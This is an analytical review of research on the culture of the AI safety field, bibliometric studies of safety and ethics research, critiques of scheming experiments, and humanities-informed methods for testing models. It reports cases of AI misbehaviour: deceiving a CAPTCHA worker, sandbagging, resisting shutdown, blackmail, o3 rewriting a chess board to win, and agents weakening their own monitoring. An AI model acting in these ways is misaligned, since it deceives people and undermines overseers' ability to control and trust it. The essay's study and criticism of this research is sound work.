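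Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the idea to AI safety in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the paper in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed had been meeting members of the community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and thought of them as a close group outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up a charity, the FTX Future Fund, that gave large grants for work on AI risk. Ahmed wanted to see what effect the money would have. Her group began with the fund and worked outwards to the people and institutions around it, as she explains in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink.

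A talk summary from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities that the group examined:

- Online community-building, through web forums and career advice. Ahmed says that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Forecasting, in which members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster.
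- Research papers. Members post many of them on forums without peer review, and others build on them quickly because they think the problem is urgent.
- Prize competitions. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own estimates about AI.

Ahmed's group concluded that these activities reinforce one another and that the community's moral convictions have merged with its claims to knowledge. A student might read a forecast, change career on an adviser's recommendation, write a forum paper that relies on the forecast, and win a prize from a fund whose staff also believe it. If the forecast is wrong, the mistake can go uncorrected through all these steps even if everyone is honest. The group also argued that community members take these ideas with them into jobs at companies, universities and government.

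The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business in November 2022, but the community kept growing, so it did not depend on one donor. Its members also did not all share the same beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors treated the fund's money as an ordinary grant that freed them from teaching a course. People wearing clothes with effective altruist slogans told Ahmed they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

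As with the history of the TESCREAL movements, an account of how a belief spreads does not show that the belief is false. Wang, who cites the study, also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines dominating people, published long before effective altruism existed. Most academic fields also recruit students, share a reading list and award prizes, and Ahmed's group did not study another field for comparison.

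Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that included the study and the TESCREAL article. They told Hendrix that several papers in the issue had struggled to find a publisher. They thought reviewers in computing disliked papers that named power as a problem. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work, in a process Metcalf called "supportive". The editors may have been right about the earlier reviewers, but review by sympathetic colleagues is close to what critics object to in AI safety.

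Safety researchers seem to have said little in public about the study. When somebody posted its abstract and introduction on a forum many of them use, the few comments were about how hard the text was to read and what its main point was. Some safety researchers have made criticisms of their field similar to the study's.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or one of 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They called a paper "pure" if all its terms came from one list; 9.5 per cent were mixed. They labelled authors by the same method and studied the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

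Of these authors, 51.0 per cent were mixed, which hardly suggests two separate camps. Yet Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of co-author links stay within one camp. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. These percentages imply that for every link between the camps there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then:

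(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

The result matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation apparently divided authors into only two groups, safety and ethics, with no mixed group. But an author with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both a safety paper and an ethics paper. The links between the groups therefore presumably come from mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller counted in one group or the other.

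The labels are also a problem because they come from the same papers as the links. Two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label, whatever they think of the other camp. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this also breaks the connection between label and paper, so the check cannot show how much of the separation comes from using the same papers for both labels and links.

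Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because some researchers have very many co-authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top group's share to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of extreme fragility, but the same happens with shuffled labels. In the abstract they published in July 2026, they say that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections, but their results give that figure for authors.

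Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. The difference is moderate, and the labelling may explain part of it. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review. Safety researchers who work only with close colleagues and post only preprints are therefore missing from the data, so the real separation could be wider.

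### Who discusses whose ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include preprints. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They used the language model GPT-6 Luna to score all but 19 of these 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the concerns of both fields). They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high.

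| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that talk of future catastrophe hides present harm. Safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two fields, mostly because more of them mentioned the other field at all (40 per cent, against 25 per cent of ethics papers). Among papers that mentioned the other field, bridging was about equally common on both sides.

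The two fields meet most often over value alignment. About three in ten of the bridging and confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged ones. The pattern is similar for reward models. Researchers who want to bridge the fields use such methods to ask whose values a system should follow, while their opponents doubt that anyone can combine disputed values into one target. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness against attacks, but none of the bridging or confronting papers do.

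Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores against their own. At first, agreement beyond chance was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but those figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were.

They checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three small groups, but only 100 of the papers it had called disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have mislabelled up to 3 per cent of all the papers it called disengaged, or roughly 100 papers. Correcting that many errors would lower the share of disengaged papers only from 95.4 to about 92.5 per cent, but the three small groups together would grow by more than half. The main result is therefore solid, but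 comparisons between the small groups are tentative.

The word "disengagement" also implies more than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss them. A researcher who studies how programs process blurred photographs, for example, may have no reason to discuss those tensions.

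### What counts as AI safety

These studies define AI safety differently. Ahmed's group looked for people who share certain ideas, Roytburg and Miller searched for certain words, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for work from certain conferences, laboratories and authors. The researcher with the blurred photographs could count as a safety researcher in both bibliometric studies without having heard of effective altruism, so Ahmed's findings about the community's beliefs may not apply to the thousands of authors in those two studies.

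Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a wide definition of AI safety that covers any work to reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, most of the ethics papers are also safety papers, and the two counts describe specialisation within one field. Surgeons seldom write papers with epidemiologists either, but medicine is still considered one field. Such a gap does harm when one group's remedy causes the problem that the other studies, as when a toxicity filter silences speakers of a dialect. Counting co-authors cannot show how often this happens, so researchers would have to test the remedies.

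### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers on both sides who do discuss the other field often question what tests of AI models can prove. Some of the most detailed criticism of this kind comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. They take the danger seriously but think the research repeats mistakes made in attempts to teach apes language.

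In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, almost as a child, and they taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. Other researchers reported similar feats, usually as anecdotes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in no clear order and ended with "you". He may have learned only that more signing brought food sooner. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field dried up.

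Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In a famous story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the web browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper control. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This could simply show that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the task. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version of this test, in which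 researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. The model may waver in the same way, but nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretend", "know" and "willing". In one study, models could tell records of tests from records of real conversations, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that a program that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs knows where its own computer is. They accept some results, including that OpenAI's o3 model cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.

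A safety researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the article and agreed with much of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. The researcher said that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires controls, but that a single counterexample, however artificial the situation, is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. According to the researcher, the best-known blackmail experiment, in which a model threatened to reveal an employee's affair, was designed to test that claim. Summerfield and colleagues had written that the experiment's designers "admit" in supplementary material how much pressure they put on the model, but the researcher said the designers had disclosed this prominently from the start.

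The researcher disagreed most about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor who plays a gangster without being one. The researcher replied that users nearly always meet the same character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants. Another respondent pointed out that deceiving somebody means trying to make them believe what you do not believe yourself, so nobody can study deception without attributing beliefs. Both replies are reasonable, but they make good controls more important. If a model resists shutdown no more often than it switches desserts, there is no need to suppose it wants to survive.

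Since then, agents have misbehaved without anyone designing a scenario to tempt them. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in 2026 had received routine instructions. This is a good answer to the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived scenarios. But a list of incidents does not show what the agents were trying to do, or how common such incidents are unless the company also reports how many tasks passed without one.

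### Speed and outside review

Summerfield and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the community. A small, close group whose members expect very powerful AI soon wrote most of the scheming papers, and as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main ones had been formally peer reviewed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* extends this argument to the whole field.

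Researchers have practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models have changed. People who already know one another can also exchange results and hire colleagues quickly. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers let ChatGPT write their reports. Most machine learning researchers, whatever their subject, now put their papers online before peer review.

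The drawbacks are harder to see from inside the community. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering existing methods.

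Much of the money also comes from a small group of funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so this criticism comes from within the same network.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. The employee said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would become than about its dangers. Outsiders studying company research cannot correct for this if they never see the rejected drafts.

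Insularity is most harmful when the same people invent a scenario, run it and decide what the model's behaviour means, as in much research on scheming. It matters less when others can rerun the work, and Summerfield and colleagues praise the field for publishing its data and code. Researchers could also get outside review without delaying publication, by releasing a result immediately and paying a group that doubts it to try to reproduce it.

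Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied the AI ethics community the way Ahmed's group studied the AI safety community.

### Proposed rules of evidence

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie proposed a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. He argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than most claims in AI because a safety paper has to show that a system will not do something, even rarely and even when somebody tries to provoke it, whereas an ordinary paper shows that a system can do something.

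To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate nobody could establish by trials alone. The 3,000-trial figure also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. Navaie accepts that no set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe. His code is meant to make claims easier to check, and it allows researchers to withhold dangerous details from the public while showing them to reviewers.

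Navaie tried some of his criteria on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst cases or attacks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and plans a larger study with a second reader. The result about independent checks is also weaker than it looks, because other researchers have rarely had time to replicate a new paper's claim before it is published. It would be fairer to look for replications published in the year or two after each paper.

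Navaie expects that laboratories will hesitate to adopt the code alone, since the first to do so would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Conferences and funders could apply the same rules to everyone. A few donors fund much of the field's work, so one of them could start by reserving part of every large grant for a replication by people outside the community.

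## 2023–2026: Humanities and social science methods in testing AI models

Navaie's code would make tests of AI models easier to check, but it does not specify what the tests should measure. Since 2023, social scientists and humanities scholars, some employed by AI companies, have proposed that testers define a concept before measuring it, and study the people who use a model as well as the text it produces.

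### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort safety tests into three layers. The group, all at Google DeepMind, starts from Leveson's principle that safety depends on the whole system, and illustrates the layers with misinformation:

- Capability tests examine the model itself, for example how often it states falsehoods.
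- Human interaction tests examine people using the model, for example whether they believe the falsehoods, and whether a label on machine-made text makes a difference.
- Systemic impact tests examine society, the economy or the environment, for example whether people lose trust in the news and whether any institution can correct a false story.

A result at one layer does not determine the result at the next. For example, a model that seldom makes mistakes could mislead more people than a less accurate one if its users stop checking its output.

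The group then listed every relevant test it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and three quarters examined only text. Four dealt with audio and none with video. The 83 tests of how models represent social groups were also narrow, and several covered only gender or skin colour.

Testers now work at all three layers, but unevenly. Capability tests are routine, while tests with users are mostly large one-off studies. In 2025 researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The same year, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness, though researchers cannot tell from the study which caused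 which. Systemic effects are the hardest to test, because researchers have no comparable society without language models to use as a control.

Even basic reporting is patchy. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They left out effects on users and society, which depend on how people use a model. They scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Scores ran from 0, for nothing on a subject, to 3, for enough detail to understand the test.

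Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison is not quite fair, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject, so outsiders who ignored a subject were left out of the sample, while developers who ignored it scored 0. The trend among developers is better evidence. Their quarterly scores, averaged by year, fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025 for detail on environmental impact, and from 0.9 to 0.6 for detail on bias. Meta, for instance, reported on bias thoroughly for its early models and only vaguely for its latest. An employee of one for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay."

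### A measurement problem

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. Social scientists have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. Two members of the group, Hanna Wallach and Abigail Jacobs, had earlier applied the idea of construct validity to COMPAS. The group now adapts a scheme from political science with four levels, and works through it for text that demeans social groups:

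1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition tied to things a tester can observe. The testers might choose to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and look for patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the annotators, their instructions and the rule for adding up what they find.
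4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

AI researchers often seem to skip the second level. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition, leaving them to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Writing out the second level lets people without technical training join the debate. For example, people with disabilities might object that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational".

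Wallach and colleagues do not compare tests built with and without their scheme. An explicit definition can also still be poor. In their example, the testers add up the patterns, so calling somebody inspirational would count as much as comparing them to vermin. But a critic can see this fault and propose different weights, which is harder when the choice is hidden in the annotators' instructions.

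In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well existing benchmarks meet such standards. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, searched the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks, and used a language model to help remove unsuitable articles. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the remaining 445.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
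|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes at least some questions from whatever was easily available | 39.3% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about four in ten of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Questions chosen for convenience can also mislead. One popular source is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. The lack of statistical testing also matters, because if one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another 84, chance alone could easily explain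 the difference.

When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.52. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. More importantly, it records what researchers wrote about their tests, and a poorly justified test can still work. ImageNet, for example, ranked model designs reliably, although nobody had shown that it measured vision in general.

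*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) aims to calculate validity from benchmark scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and their scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities. In the simplest statistical model, a score is λf + e, where f is the shared ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is error specific to that benchmark. But the calculation cannot show what f is. If all the benchmarks are multiple-choice, skill at eliminating wrong options becomes part of f and looks like reasoning.

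### Eight provocations

While these researchers borrowed from the social sciences, Klein and colleagues wanted AI researchers to learn from the humanities. They published eight provocations in 2025 and revised them in January 2026, adding a next step for each.

| Provocation | Suggested next step |
|---|---|
| Models make words, but people make meaning | Learn theories of language from outside computational linguistics |
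| AI requires an understanding of culture | State whether "culture" means a group of people or the works they create |
| AI can never be "representative" | Stop pursuing a representative dataset, and describe the perspectives in the one you have |
| Bigger models are not always better models | Ask first whether a small model would do, and involve experts on the subject |
| Not all training data is equivalent | Consider what the data are culturally, as well as how they affect performance |
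| Openness is not an easy fix | Ask whose knowledge you are using, whether you may use it, and what harm could follow |
| Limited access to compute enables corporate capture | Identify your own role in capitalism, and look for ways to benefit more than a rich few |
| AI universalism creates narrow human subjects | Acknowledge the history of reducing people to data, and imagine freer alternatives |

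Some of these steps, such as defining "culture", would take an afternoon. Others, such as identifying one's role in capitalism, give an engineer little idea of what to do next.

Whether AI can ever be representative depends on what it is supposed to represent. A pollster can draw a fair sample of British voters by defining who belongs to that population and giving each person a known chance of selection. Nobody can do this for human culture, because there is no list of everything people have said and made, and much of it is lost, like James Hemings's conversations. The provocation that AI can never be representative is right about training data for a general-purpose model, but too sweeping for a test with a limited purpose, such as judging last year's comments on one news site. Improving a sample can also be worthwhile even if it stays imperfect. Buolamwini and Gebru's more balanced set of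 portraits revealed errors that older collections had hidden.

Klein and colleagues call efforts to reduce bias and document data necessary, but object that these efforts cannot fill every gap or remove the inequality behind it. They want researchers to mark what is missing. The historian Jessica Marie Johnson, one of the group, borrows the "null value" from databases, where it marks an empty entry, to keep a place for people whose stories nobody can recover. Benchmark makers could similarly list the groups for which they have no questions or no qualified judges.

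The provocation about words and meaning relies on the literary theorist Roland Barthes's view that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation and not on the author's intention. Klein and colleagues add this view to Bender and Koller's argument that meaning requires a speaker's intention, which they find useful for conversations. On Barthes's view, a model's text can mean a great deal even if nobody intended it. A tester therefore has to ask who is reading, because the same answer may reassure one patient and insult another.

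Barthes's theory applies equally to text written by people, so it cannot show that models lack understanding. It is also of little use when an output's effect does not depend on a reader's interpretation, as when a command deletes a company's files.

Klein and colleagues end with a warning against extraction, in which computer scientists take ideas from the humanities while the departments that produce them lose money and influence. They want humanities scholars to join projects from the start, as paid partners and co-authors. They also ask AI researchers who make claims about culture to cite at least one or two experts on it. Wallach's group, by contrast, says AI researchers can use its measurement scheme without talking to a social scientist, though it recommends consulting one when the stakes are high. That makes the scheme easier to adopt, but it invites the superficial work that Forsythe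 expected from designers who took up ethnography without training.

### Models as cultural technologies

Testers also look for different things depending on what they think a language model is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), one of the group, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. In the group's view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from.

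Like AI models, markets and bureaucracies summarise more information than anyone could read, and lose some of it. A buyer can't tell from a price how a product was made. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market. Farrell and colleagues expect models to do worst in situations that are rare in their training data, and ask whether models will make culture more uniform.

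Benchmarks that score each answer separately cannot show whether AI makes people's writing more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that language models were no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, though they accepted that future systems might be more like agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The obvious objection is that models, unlike catalogues, now act. When *AI as Social Technology* appeared, companies were selling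 models that carried out long tasks by themselves, and later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had weakened monitoring and broken into outside systems.

The comparison with bureaucracies is stronger. A bureaucracy can evict a family without having a mind, and people control it with rules, records and appeals. The cultural view can therefore cover agents, if testers examine what a system does as well as what it writes. It explains less about how an agent might get around a rule, which safety researchers have studied in much more detail.

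### Interpretation as a test

The most organised attempt to bring humanities methods into AI development is Doing AI Differently, a programme of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Gray (2025), in *doing AI differently workshop at Royal Academy of Engineering, 13-14th March 2025*, describes an early meeting where more than 70 researchers discussed new model designs and ways for people and machines to work together. The programme's white paper, *Doing AI Differently*, published in July 2025, argues that narrow performance measures shape today's systems and miss the ambiguity of human experience, and that the humanities should help design AI from the start. The New Real's *Doing AI Differently* announced £1 million for four projects by researchers in Britain, Canada and the United States.

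*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the programme's ideas to benchmarks. In hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, meaning depends on context, a work can have several valid interpretations, and ambiguity is sometimes desirable, as in a poem. Most benchmarks, by contrast, have one right answer per question and count disagreement as error.

They recommend that tests run over several exchanges, include people, and measure the cultural context along with the output. The first recommendation comes from the "hermeneutic circle", in which a reader uses one line to understand a poem and the whole poem to understand the line. Similarly, a tester should use single conversations to understand a model's general behaviour, then reread the conversations with that behaviour in mind.

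Kommers and colleagues also describe the attention mechanism, by which a model relates each word in a text to the others, as an example of this circle. The analogy is loose, because a human interpreter can also ask whether a reading is justified. They do not explain how a tester should reject a bad interpretation, and without some way to do that, no model could fail the test.

### One test, worked both ways

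Suppose a company wants to test its model's knowledge of Chinese customs. It writes 100 questions with four options each. One question is which gift many families avoid: tea, oranges, a clock or money in a red envelope. The answer is a clock, because the Chinese for "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a dying parent. The model gets 90 questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, about 87 of its correct answers came from knowledge and three from lucky guesses. The company can run the test in minutes and repeat it on every new model.

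The company then writes 20 conversations and asks three people from Chinese families, of different ages and regions, to read the model's answers. In one conversation, a user says that her grandfather, a retired clockmaker from Guangzhou, is about to turn 80, and that she has found a clock he has wanted for years. The model tells her never to give a clock to a Chinese person.

Two readers call this bad advice because it follows the custom without considering the grandfather himself. They say the model could have suggested asking the family, or having him pay her a coin, which many people think turns the gift into a purchase. The third reader thinks the warning was right, because a hint of death would be worst at an eightieth birthday. The testers record all three opinions and the reasons for them. They also continue the conversation by having the user reply that her grandfather laughs at the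 superstition, to see whether the model takes this into account or simply agrees with whatever she says.

The multiple-choice score accurately measured whether the model recognised customs, but the company wanted to know whether the model could advise people who live with those customs. The score is still useful because a model must recognise a custom to advise anyone about it.

Reading the conversations takes much longer. At 15 minutes per conversation, three readers need 15 hours for each model, and a different three might disagree with them. The company can check by giving the same conversations to a second group that has not seen the first group's opinions. If both groups object to the same answers, the finding is repeatable even without an answer key. If they do not, either three readers were too few or the question has no generally accepted answer. Once the readers have identified a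 type of mistake, such as applying a custom without considering the person, engineers can write hundreds of similar cases and have software grade them, while readers check a sample.

Multiple-choice tests can give unstable results too. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues studied a popular questionnaire that maps people's political views. Language models gave different answers depending on how the researchers forced them to choose an option, and their answers changed again when they could respond freely.

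### What standard tests have missed

The clearest evidence that tests with people find additional problems comes from medicine. In a 2025 study led by Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review, 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and said what they thought might be wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used other sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick up the right suggestion from the model's answer, which a score for medical knowledge would not have revealed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

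When Bean's group had language models play the patients, the results did not predict how real people would do. Simulated users can still help with other questions. Kommers and colleagues cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others of behaviours that make models seem human, such as expressing empathy and building a relationship. Ibrahim's group used a model to play the user, and most of these behaviours appeared only after several exchanges, so a test with a single prompt would have missed them. The group then confirmed with more than 1,000 people that the behaviours affected how human the model seemed.

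These are social science experiments, and there is less evidence of this kind for close reading. One of the nearest examples is a 2025 study in which Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tested whether a language model could write like someone from the past. Showing a current model examples of old prose did not produce a convincing period style. Further training on such prose produced imitations that fooled a program used to judge them, but human readers could still tell them from the real thing. According to Klein and colleagues, Underwood and others are now training a model only on nineteenth-century English writing.
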